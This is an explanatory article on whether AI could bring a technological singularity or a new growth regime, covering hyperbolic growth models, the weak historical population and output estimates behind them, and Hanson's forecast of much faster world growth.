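# Is a technological singularity the next change in the pace of human growth, and can anything be forecast beyond it?

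## What are an inflection in growth and a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a proposed transition after which change would run far faster than before, or in directions nobody could have foreseen. Most writers who expect one think machines more capable than people will cause it. An inflection in growth is a lasting shift of the whole economy to a faster or slower pace of growth. In calculus, the word instead means the point where a curve starts to bend the other way. The world has gone through at least two large inflections in growth, around the spread of farming and the spread of industry, and the argument that artificial intelligence will bring another rests partly on that record. The strength of that argument depends on what people mean by "singularity", a word they use in at least four ways.

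### Growth rates and doubling times

The usual measure of growth is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary of his research for the foundation Open Philanthropy, defines it equivalently as the number of people in the world multiplied by their average income. GWP can therefore double because there are twice as many people, because people are twice as rich, or through some mix of the two. Until about 1800, nearly all the growth came from population, since most people, as Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, lived barely above subsistence.

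The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year. Dividing 70 by that percentage gives roughly the number of years GWP takes to double. At 3% a year, roughly the average since 1900, GWP doubles in about 23 years. At 0.3% it takes about 230 years, and at 0.03% about 2,300.

Those rates correspond to stages in the estimates of past output. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), the longer version of the research, reports that GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took some 6,400 years and the next about 500. The early figures are rough, but few people dispute that growth was far slower in the farming era than it is today.

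A new technology can transform daily life without producing an inflection in growth. The sceptical side in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, points out that electricity, the chemical industry and the computer each remade the material world, yet US growth stayed near 2% a year throughout.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and every doubling takes as long as the one before. An economy that doubles every 1,000 years is four times its starting size after 2,000 years and eight times after 3,000. It eventually gets very large, but its size is finite at every date.

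If each doubling takes half as long as the last (1,000 years, then 500, 250, 125 and so on), the total time approaches 2,000 years but never passes it. After ten doublings, or about 1,998 years, the economy is 1,024 times its original size. After twenty, it is about a million times its original size, and about 17 hours of the 2,000 years remain. The infinitely many doublings still to come all fit into those 17 hours. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date at which the size becomes infinite is called a finite-time singularity.

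Growth can keep speeding up without ever reaching infinity. Suppose the doublings take 1,000 years, 500, 333, 250, 200 and so on, so that the nth doubling takes 1,000/n years. Growth accelerates for ever, but the total time has no upper limit, so the economy never becomes infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord draws attention to this neglected middle ground and shows that the equation most modellers use rules it out, although slightly different equations allow it. One of his examples, doubly exponential growth, behaves roughly like the middle column below.

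| | Constant doubling time (exponential) | First length divided by 2, 3, 4 … | Each length half the last (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 2nd doubling | 1,000 years | 500 years | 500 years |
| 3rd doubling | 1,000 years | 333 years | 250 years |
| 10th doubling | 1,000 years | 100 years | 2 years |
| Total for 10 doublings | 10,000 years | 2,929 years | 1,998 years |
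| Total for 20 doublings | 20,000 years | 3,598 years | just under 2,000 years |
| Total for endless doublings | no limit | no limit | 2,000 years |

The historical record is messier than any of these. In a blog post called *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano listed the doublings of world output since the year 0, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. The doublings up to 1975 took 1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took longer. The list looks much more like the right-hand column than the left up to 1975, but like neither since then.

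The standard equation for hyperbolic growth is short:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy, t is time in years, s is a constant, and B is the scale exponent, which sets how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s·y^B. Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^B. If B is 0, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does, which produces the halving series. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to world population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added random shocks, fitted the result to GWP since 10,000 BCE and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

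How long does such an economy have before its equation gives an infinite value? Put everything that contains y on one side, so that y^−(1+B) dy = s dt, and integrate from the present size y₀:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

As time passes the right-hand side shrinks, and y becomes infinite when it reaches zero, at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). The present growth rate g₀ equals s·y₀^B, so both s and y₀ drop out:

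time left = 1/(B × g₀)

The time left before the singularity can be calculated from the current growth rate and B, without knowing the size of the economy. At 3% growth with B = 1, it is 1/0.03, or about 33 years. With Roodman's B of 0.55, it is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Slower growth makes the time left longer, so at 2% growth the 61 years become 91.

Roodman's median date for infinity is 2047, which is 28 years after his data end in 2019, rather than 61. He starts from the size of the economy in 2019 and uses the growth rate that his fitted model implies for an economy of that size. As he notes, the world economy has grown more slowly than the model predicts since 1990, and using the observed rate of 3% instead gives 61 years.

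### Four claims with one name

Anders Sandberg, who surveyed the mathematical models, complained in *Models of singularity* (2011) that writers mix different meanings of "singularity" so often that some critics would rather drop the word. Four of those meanings matter for the question of growth.

One meaning of "singularity" is the point at which a modelled growth curve becomes infinite. Hardly anyone takes this literally as a forecast. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field believes the modelled quantity will become infinite; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality at some earlier date. Roodman gives a simple reason why it must. Calculus treats innovation as an infinite number of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly. Real innovations take time to adopt, and with any such delay the calculations produce very large numbers instead of infinite ones. Even Ray Kurzweil,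 the futurist most associated with the singularity, thought a mathematical one unlikely.

Another is the intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument gives a reason to expect machines to improve, but it does not cover how much each generation would improve on the one before,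 how long each would take, or what would happen to output.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave "singularity" its best-known meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes Good's passage. He defined it by the limits of foresight, as the point where "our models must be discarded" because intelligence greater than ours would be driving events. Vinge traced the word to John von Neumann, who had spoken of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress.

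The economist Robin Hanson used "singularity" to mean a change in growth that a statistician could in principle measure. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expected a break with past trends more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions. In a passage that Econlib (2008) reproduced, he suggested that world output might come to double in a week to a month. That growth would be extremely fast but finite, and it would be a new growth regime in the same sense as the earlier ones.

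People who hold one of these views often hold several, but none of them requires the others. The infinity, for example, follows from the equation whatever the world does next. An economy could follow a hyperbola for ten thousand years and then leave it by slowing down, without thinking machines or anything else that a competent forecaster would find baffling.

An intelligence explosion might barely show up in the growth figures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superintelligent machines to kill everyone, has said he mainly expects growth of 5% a year until a nearly instant catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes this remark and builds a scenario on the same view, in which output follows an ordinary path until 2030 and drops to zero in 2031. If that happened, Good would have been right about the machines, but GWP would not have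 accelerated noticeably. Nothing would have become infinite either. Ord shows that improvement can't reach infinity in a finite time if each round takes at least some fixed minimum time, however large the gain per round.

Vinge's limit on foresight could also arrive without faster growth. He listed several routes to superhuman intelligence besides computers that surpass us, among them close links between people and machines and biological improvement of the human brain. Not all of these involve machines that design their successors. Vinge expected change to be very fast, but prediction could fail just as badly if new kinds of minds wanted new kinds of things while GWP kept rising at 3% a year.

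The world has already entered a faster but finite growth regime. Between 1400 and the early twentieth century, growth rose about tenfold without becoming infinite and without machines that could think. A future regime might not need Good's machine either. Davidson's case for much faster growth depends on AI that can replace human workers in most jobs, including scientific research, which is a lower bar than far surpassing the cleverest person alive. Roodman notes that hardly anybody foresaw the last two regimes, but Hanson evidently thinks he can say something about the next, since he gives numerical estimates for it.

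Only this last claim, of a faster finite regime, is strictly about an inflection in growth, and it is easily overlooked among the others. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky divides the subject into three schools: Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's event horizon, and the accelerating change of Kurzweil, who holds that information technology improves exponentially. Computers improved exponentially for decades while the economy's overall pace stayed the same, so even Kurzweil's school, which sounds closest to a claim about growth, need not imply an inflection.

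### Explosive growth as a threshold

Most writers call growth explosive when it reaches 30% a year or more. Davidson chose this threshold because it is ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, output would double every two to three years, and each year would bring a decade's worth of improvement in areas such as housing, medicine and computers. He illustrates the pace with electrification, which took from about 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. The move from the first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, to billions of smartphones would have taken four years.

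The threshold also makes it possible to use the hyperbolic equation without accepting its prediction of infinite output, because growth reaches the threshold while output is still finite. If growth starts at 3% and B = 1, the growth rate reaches 30% after 30 years, when the economy is ten times its present size and the equation is about three years from predicting infinite output. With B = 0.55, growth reaches 30% after about 55 years, when the economy is 66 times its present size. Someone who is certain that the equation must fail before its final date can therefore still ask whether it will fail before growth becomes explosive.

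The 30% threshold for explosive growth is a round number, and nothing special happens to an economy that reaches it. A permanent rise to 10% a year would more than triple the present pace and would be an inflection, though far short of explosive growth. A single year of 30% growth, such as during recovery from a disaster, would not be an inflection because it would not last.

The 30% figure is still used partly because it shows how far apart the forecasts are. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts growth above 30% a year with economist Daron Acemoglu's expectation that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years. Ten years of 30% growth would make the world economy about fourteen times its current size.

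## How reliable is the record of past growth?

Nobody counted the world's people or measured their output in 5000 BCE, so economists estimate world output at that date by multiplying a rough guess at the population by an assumed average income. Such estimates are good enough to show that growth has sped up, but they are much weaker evidence of when it did so and how smoothly. Forecasts that extend the historical pattern depend on both.

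### A figure for 5000 BCE, step by step

Roodman estimates GWP in 5000 BCE at $2.02 billion, in 1990 dollars, by multiplying a population of 5 million by an average income of $404 a year. The population figure comes from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Richard Jones and Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers.

Roodman's figure of $404 for 5000 BCE is interpolated from earlier and later dates, not based on evidence from 5000 BCE itself. He assumes that people in 10,000 BCE lived on $400 a year, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took to be bare subsistence. For 1 CE he uses Maddison's estimate of $467. Between those dates, he assumes that income rose in step with population, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 5 million in 5000 BCE, which on that scale is about 6% of the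 way to the 168 million of 1 CE. Moving income 6% of the way from $400 to $467 gives $404.

In this series, income per head rises by 17% over ten thousand years while population rises 42-fold, so the ancient GWP figures are little more than population estimates converted to dollars. The assumption behind them comes from Malthus's theory that when people produced more food, more children survived, until income per head fell back to subsistence. The theory may well be right, but a series built on it can't show whether average incomes ever rose much in prehistory.

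*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background study for the book *What We Owe the Future*, identifies just two serious attempts at a long-run series for world output. One is Maddison's, which went back only to 1 CE and which other scholars have continued as the Maddison Project. The other is by De Long, whose doublings Christiano listed. His *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) extended the series back a million years.

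De Long had no records of ancient incomes, so he inferred them from population growth. He noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when its average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of average annual income. By this method, people in a population growing by 0.1% a year were about $117 a year richer than people in a population that wasn't growing.

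The method gives $381 for 5000 BCE, close to Roodman's figure, but Roodman doubts that the relation holds so far back. It comes from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence, and De Long applied it to a period when population growth kept pushing them back down. De Long's and Maddison's series also differ in the direction of change. Maddison later estimated that average income fell from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. De Long's estimates rise from $404 to $494 in the first thousand years and barely change in the next five hundred.

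De Long's preferred figure for 5000 BCE is much lower, at $103 a head and $0.51 billion in total. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for them. This leaves growth rates before 1800 unchanged but makes the later acceleration look considerably larger. Roodman omits the adjustment because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, and nobody knows by how much.

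### Populations before farming

The figures for foragers are weaker still. In 1960 Edward Deevey estimated that about 1 million people were alive in 300,000 BCE, by multiplying a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre by an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres. De Long and Roodman both use his numbers. Hanson (2000) dismissed them as "forty year old speculations" and preferred Kenneth Weiss's 1984 figure of half a million people for the period between 1 million and 500,000 BCE.

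Roodman found that Weiss's population figures were inconsistent. Weiss had assumed 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives about 9.7 million people, roughly 19 times the half a million he printed. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake. Either the density or the total could be wrong. If the total is right, the density should be about 0.014 people per square kilometre, which is close to Deevey's. Roodman kept Deevey's figures because he thought nobody had clearly improved on them.

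### How far errors move the growth rate

*Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) describes HYDE, a database of past population and land use that climate researchers use. Its compilers put the uncertainty in population at ±100% in 10,000 BCE, ±75% in 1 CE, ±25% in 1700, ±5% in 1900 and ±1% in 2000. For 10,000 BCE, their central estimate is 4.4 million people, with a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million. Roodman points out that they do not say how likely the true figure is to fall inside these ranges.

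An error in a population figure matters here through its effect on growth. The average growth rate between two dates is

g = ln(P₂/P₁)/T

where P₁ and P₂ are the two populations and T is the number of years between them. McEvedy and Jones's totals of 168 million in 1 CE and 265 million in 1000 give 0.046% a year, which is a doubling about every 1,500 years. Suppose that each total could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true numbers were 112 million and 398 million, population grew by 0.13% a year and doubled about every 550 years. If they were 252 million and 177 million, population shrank by nearly a third over the thousand years.

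Two errors of this size in opposite directions multiply or divide the ratio P₂/P₁ by 2.25, which changes the growth rate by about 81/T percentage points. That is only 0.016 points over 5,000 years, but 0.8 points over a century, far more than the growth rate of any century in the ancient figures. Two errors in the same direction cancel, so a series could be much too high throughout and still give the right growth rates.

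Applying HYDE's percentages to the populations in Roodman's series shows which accelerations are secure.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Range allowed by HYDE's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 4 to 168 | 0.04% | 0.02% to no upper limit |
| 1 to 1700 | 168 to 603 | 0.08% | 0.03% to 0.17% |
| 1700 to 1900 | 603 to 1,563 | 0.48% | 0.34% to 0.64% |
| 1900 to 2000 | 1,563 to 6,077 | 1.36% | 1.30% to 1.42% |

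The top row has no upper limit because an error of minus 100% allows a starting population of nobody.

Growth accelerated after 1700 even under the least favourable combination of errors. If the population was as low as 42 million in 1 CE and as high as 754 million in 1700, growth still at least doubled, from 0.17% to 0.34% a year. The acceleration within the farming era is much less certain. If there were 294 million people in 1 CE, which is within HYDE's range, growth averaged 0.04% a year over the previous ten thousand years and could have slowed to as little as 0.03% afterwards.

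Roodman tested whether errors like these would change his fitted curve. He scaled all his GWP figures down together, by a factor of 2.7 for the oldest and by almost nothing for the newest, and then scaled them up by the same factors. The scale exponent B ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, and the median date for infinite output only from 2043 to 2050. This is reassuring about errors that all run in one direction, but the test doesn't cover a figure that is too high next to one that is too low, which can create or hide a change of pace. The writer Holden Karnofsky, who has relied on Roodman's projection, accepts in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that better data could overturn the fit and he would then need a new extrapolation.

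### Why the estimates agree

Published estimates of world population agree closely, which makes them look more certain than HYDE's ranges suggest they are. According to Roodman, they rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date. De Long found them so similar that he thought it made no difference which he used, but added that this did not mean they were correct, "just that they are the same".

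These estimates are similar largely because their authors borrowed from one another. Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for dates before 1500. HYDE's compilers took most of their figures for dates before 1950 from McEvedy and Jones, from Maddison and from the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, who appears to have copied an earlier author. Maddison, HYDE and Roodman roughly agree about the year 1000 mostly because all three rely on McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Later users seldom check the underlying estimates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates De Long's series, though it notes that AI Impacts had not analysed his estimates in depth. De Long said in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), a reprint of his paper, that his thinking on many of the issues had changed.

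Changing a single population estimate can turn an early acceleration in growth into a slowdown. Kenneth Blaxter, who may well have been wrong, put the population around 5000 BCE at about 40 million, some eight times the usual figure. If the usual figures for other dates are right, his estimate implies that growth slowed from 0.046% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE to 0.029% a year between 5000 BCE and 1 CE. The usual estimate implies that it sped up from 0.004% to 0.07%.

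The economic historian Timothy Guinnane makes the fullest case against these figures in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). He argues that McEvedy and Jones's numbers for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. The two were open about this, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They admitted having almost no data on Germany before the late Middle Ages but still estimated its population. Their estimates for Burma go back to 400 BCE, but their evidence was a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871.

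Guinnane inferred from the numbers how they filled such gaps. Between the years 1 and 1000, population exactly doubles in 35% of their countries, and in 63% it either stays the same or rises by a multiple of 50%. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900. In other places they seem to have judged what sort of economy a region had and then estimated how many people it could support. A researcher who used their population figures to measure economic growth would therefore be partly measuring their judgments about the economy.

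The most serious problem for the study of long-run growth is how McEvedy and Jones defended their world population total for 1 CE. They preferred a figure 100 million below the one for 1000 CE because it better fitted an exponential curve, which they thought everyone agreed described population growth. Anyone who fits a curve to that figure is therefore partly measuring the shape McEvedy and Jones expected. They expected steady growth until the late Middle Ages, so their numbers probably smooth over real spurts and collapses.

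Guinnane mainly criticizes economists who compare individual countries, and his argument applies less fully to world totals, because rounding errors in a hundred countries partly cancel when added together. But if an author assumes that the populations of a third of the world's countries doubled over the same thousand years, many of those estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and the errors from that shared assumption will not cancel.

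### More rows without more information

A historian might have two population estimates for a region, 100 people in one year and 200 a thousand years later, and use a smooth curve to fill in nine figures at century intervals between them. The table now has eleven rows, and growth is 0.07% a year in all ten intervals. Anyone who analyzes the rows as separate observations will find ten confirmations that growth was steady. But the historian measured growth only once, and the steadiness came from the choice of curve.

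*A historical land use data set for the Holocene; HYDE 3.2* (2016) gives a population figure for every thousand years before 1 CE and every hundred years from then until 1700, although the underlying evidence is spaced much less evenly. Roodman avoided these figures, warning that interpolation adds "spurious information content". But in his own table, 18 of the 21 rows from 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE have interpolated incomes.

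The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and the survivors seem to have become richer. Historians have reconstructed French income from wages and prices in sources such as the building records of Chartres Cathedral, and they estimate that it rose by 26% between 1300 and 1400. In Roodman's world series, average income falls from $551 to $541 over the same century because his method lowers income whenever population drops, a problem he acknowledges.

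Copying across countries has the same effect as filling in dates. McEvedy and Jones divided Africa into 12 regions, and later economists split these into about 50 countries, each with its region's growth rate. Guinnane calls the results clones. He reran a well-known study by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, which found that the arrival of the potato raised population in the Old World, without the African clones. The estimated effect barely changed, from 0.033 to 0.030, but its standard error rose by half and the result was no longer statistically significant. (With every clone removed, in Africa and elsewhere, the effect was larger and significant again.)

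### What newer research has changed

Where good records exist, historians can do much better than the atlas. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield started from the 1841 census of England and Wales and worked back to 1541, using estimates of births, deaths and migration. They found that the population shrank by 0.07% a year between 1650 and 1700, whereas McEvedy and Jones estimated that it grew by 0.26% a year. For the next half-century they found growth of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.10% in the atlas. McEvedy and Jones therefore missed a period of stagnation and most of the recovery after it, even though this was only a few centuries ago in one of the best-documented countries in the world.

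Maddison revised 23% of McEvedy and Jones's country population figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. He doubled their estimate for Peru in 1000 and more than doubled their estimate for what is now the United States in 1500. Scholars still disagree widely about the Americas. Guinnane reports that early twentieth-century estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico City before European contact ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million, and that later estimates still range from 1.2 million to 6.1 million.

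The Maddison Project's 2020 revisions raised Maddison's estimates of income in pre-industrial Europe and lowered his estimates of its growth. The project has concentrated on places with usable records, and the early world totals have changed less. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, still begins in 1 CE. It combines the project's 2023 database with recent official statistics and Maddison's own figures from 2010.

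Archaeology is the most likely source of new evidence for earlier dates, but it has not yet settled the world totals. In *Development and testing scenarios for implementing land use and land cover changes* (2020), Harrison, Gaillard and colleagues still described the population estimates behind reconstructions of prehistoric land use as highly uncertain. Guinnane believes that archaeological methods could improve even a figure such as Poland's population in 1400. He blames the slow progress partly on his own profession, economics, because its leading journals publish work based on the atlas and so give researchers little reason to replace it.

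## Do past changes of growth regime predict another?

If the world economy moves through a series of growth regimes, the changes to farming and to industry may help predict the next one. Robin Hanson used this idea in the late 1990s to forecast that, on the assumptions he preferred, world output could be doubling every two weeks within about a century. The forecast is based on very few past cases, and its precision depends a good deal on which cases he counted.

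### How the model works

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes the history of world output as a few long stretches of exponential growth with transitions between them. The May 2000 version fits this model to 54 data points. Most are De Long's preferred estimates, including the extra factor of four for new kinds of goods. For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson substituted two population figures: about ten thousand people around 2 million BCE, and Weiss's disputed estimate of half a million around 750,000 BCE.

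The simplest form of the model adds exponentials. Suppose an old sector doubles every 900 years, and a new one, a thousandth of its size, doubles every 15. The new sector barely affects the total for decades, catches up after about 150 years, and from then on determines the whole economy's growth rate. Hanson thought new sectors very rarely overtook old ones this way, because most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them.

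Four exponentials fitted the data well, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, but the 58-year one matched no recognizable era. Hanson suspected that it was there only because industry took over more gradually than a simple sum allows. He therefore tried joining the regimes with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

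Here x is the old regime's contribution, y is the new regime's, and a sets how sharp the transition is. If a is 1, the formula is a simple sum. The larger a is, the more abruptly growth switches to the faster regime. As a falls towards zero, the transition becomes infinitely slow.

The economy's growth rate is then an average of the two regimes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. Each time y doubles relative to x, the ratio of the new weight to the old rises by a factor of 2^a. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change to farming, a factor of 5.3, and at 0.094 for the change to industry, a factor of 1.07. With these values, farming's share of the weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years. Industry's takes about 430 years, which is 67 of its own much shorter doubling times. Hanson's explanation was that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry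 helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology often improved farming.

With this formula, three human regimes were enough. The model has as many adjustable numbers as the sum of four exponentials, and its squared error is 8.5% smaller. These are its estimates in the May 2000 version, with the growth of animal brains added as an earlier regime for comparison:

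| Regime | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Halvings of doubling time from the previous regime | Doublings of output added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 | 9.2 by 2000 |

Each halving of the doubling time doubles the growth rate, so 7.3 halvings is a speed-up of about 160 times. The three speed-ups are very similar, but the 7.3 compares the growth of the early human population with the growth of animal brains. Hanson used estimates that the mass of the largest animals doubled every 70 million years, and that the ratio of brain volume to body volume raised to the power 2/3 doubled every 50 million. Together these imply that the largest brains doubled in size about every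 34 million years. He acknowledged that brain size does not translate directly into output, but included brain growth because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until there was an animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

### A doubling time of two weeks

To forecast the next regime, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble one of those three. If the doubling time of 6.3 years halved 7.3, 7.9 or 7.2 times, it would fall to 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks respectively. In his illustration, the transition first becomes noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate rises by 6% (from 3% to about 3.2%, for example). Within six years, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

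The sum of four exponentials gives a much less precise answer. Its speed-ups range from 1.9 to 8.1 halvings of the doubling time, so the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. The figure of about two weeks therefore depends on choosing one of two models that fit the past almost equally well.

The dates were more of a problem, because by 2000 industry had already added more doublings of output (9.2) than hunting (8.9) or farming (7.6) did in total. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting, the next regime would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Both dates fall before 2020, when industry would overtake the older regime in the same model, so industry's successor would have appeared before industry had fully arrived. Only the 16 doublings of brain size gave a date that was still in the future, 2072.

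Hanson also tried counting only the doublings that a regime completes while it is dominant. On that count, industry starts from zero in 2020, and the next regime arrives in 2067 or 2075 based on hunting and farming, or in 2120 based on brain size. The new rule moves the hunting and farming forecasts by 80 to 90 years.

Hal Finney, an early reader of the paper, wrote in a mailing-list post, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), that he had at first thought the late date for industry was a typing error, since farming is plainly a small part of a modern economy. He also doubted that industry could have a doubling time of 6.3 years when the observed figure was closer to 15. Hanson (2000) replied that the world was still in the middle of the transition, where growth is only half as fast as it will be at the end. In the May version of the paper, he conceded that he could not mean "farming"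 literally, because much of the non-farm economy had to belong to the old regime.

Hanson's reply makes it possible to check the model against later growth. A doubling time of 6.3 years is growth of about 11% a year, so growth around 2020 should have been about 5.5%, with output doubling in roughly 13 years. According to figures Open Philanthropy published with Roodman's work, world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. De Long's allowance for new goods, spread evenly over two centuries, adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, which would shorten the 19 years to about 16. Growth was still slower than the model implied, and the world economy has never reached the projected 6.3-year doubling time from which Hanson calculated the next regime.

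Hanson himself tested both models by fitting them to the data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it predicted that industry would not become dominant until about 2060. But it estimated industry's final doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that the model's timing is less reliable than its growth rates.

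But industry was well under way by 1900, so Hanson's test shows how well the models follow a transition that has already begun. Forecasting industry from hunting and farming alone is harder. Hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings. If farming had lasted for as many, at 909 years each, industry would have become dominant around the year 3230. A farming-era forecaster who used Hanson's method and knew the earlier growth rates perfectly would have been about 1,200 years late, even by the model's own date of 2020.

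### How the forecast changed between versions

In June 1998, Hanson published two different forecasts of when growth would speed up. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he predicted a new regime within the next 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he analyzed the supply of and demand for investment and put the change to fast growth roughly a century and a half away.

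The draft that Finney read in March 2000 used older population estimates for prehistory and left out brain size. It had two foraging regimes, with doubling times of 1.37 million and 130,000 years, followed by farming at 908 years and industry at 6.3. The three speed-ups halved the doubling time 3.4, 7.2 and 7.2 times. By May, Hanson had replaced the prehistoric figures, and the two foraging regimes had become one. The speed-up of 3.4 halvings was gone, and a new comparison with animal brains gave one of 7.3 instead. Hanson had good reason to look for newer population estimates, but the three speed-ups did not closely match until he made these changes.

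Later writers usually cite the revision of December 2000. It kept both models, but Hanson now wrote in the abstract that the record "weakly suggests" a new regime within a century, with a doubling time "measured in days, not years". The estimates seem to have changed little. Finney (2001), summarizing the paper in September 2001, gave the same doubling times as the May version for brain size, hunting and industry, and 904 years instead of 909 for farming. Hanson also softened his conclusion. In May he had written that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change, but in the later wording that Cold Takes quotes, it "could see" one.

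Hanson later restated the forecast in other forms. Econlib (2004) reproduced a passage in which he expected the next regime within about seven doublings of output, or seventy years, with a doubling time of 7 to 16 days. That assumes output doubles every ten years, but at the pace of 2000 to 2019, seven doublings would take about 133 years. *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, gave a looser forecast of a change within a century or so, taking less than five years, to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

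### A sample of three

Hanson's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks comes from applying each of the three past speed-ups to industry's doubling time. It is not a margin of error, because it doesn't allow for the next speed-up being larger or smaller than all three. A standard statistical calculation, which is not in Hanson's paper, shows how much difference that allowance makes.

Suppose that the speed-ups, measured in halvings, are independent draws from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, whose average and spread are unknown. The range that should contain the next draw 95% of the time is

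m ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

where m is the average of the past values, s is their standard deviation and n is how many there are. The multiplier t comes from statistical tables and grows quickly as the sample shrinks. It is about 2 for a large sample, 4.3 for three values and 12.7 for two.

The three speed-ups Hanson listed in May 2000 average 7.47 halvings of the doubling time, with a standard deviation of 0.38. This gives an interval of 7.47 ± 1.88, or 5.6 to 9.3 halvings. Starting from 6.3 years, the next doubling time would be between about 4 and 48 days. That range is far wider than Hanson's, but even a doubling time of 48 days would be astonishing.

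Without the comparison to animal brains, only 7.9 and 7.2 remain. Their average is almost the same as before, but the interval widens to 7.55 ± 7.70 halvings. Its lower end is slightly below zero, which would mean that the next regime grows more slowly than the industrial one. The table also gives the result for the speed-ups in the March 2000 draft.

| Speed-ups, in halvings | 95% interval for the next doubling time |
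|---|---|
| 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 (May 2000) | 4 to 48 days |
| 7.9 and 7.2 (May 2000, without brain size) | 1.4 hours to 7 years |
| 3.4, 7.2 and 7.2 (March 2000) | 28 minutes to 197 years |

Half an hour is not a credible doubling time for the world economy. The wide intervals show that we cannot rule out much from two or three numbers without a theory of why growth speeds up. The best single guess from the two human transitions is still about 12 days, but the data are also compatible with no acceleration.

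Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the fitted speed-ups as exact. The 7.9 depends on how fast the population grew over two million years of prehistory, which is estimated from a handful of uncertain figures. The calculation also assumes that there will be another transition of the same kind as the earlier ones.

### How often transitions happen

The estimated probability of another change in growth regime depends heavily on whether one measures the past in years or in doublings of output. This calculation, which again is not Hanson's, assumes that transitions arrive at random, with a constant chance per year or per doubling. If the expected number of transitions in a period is λ, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ).

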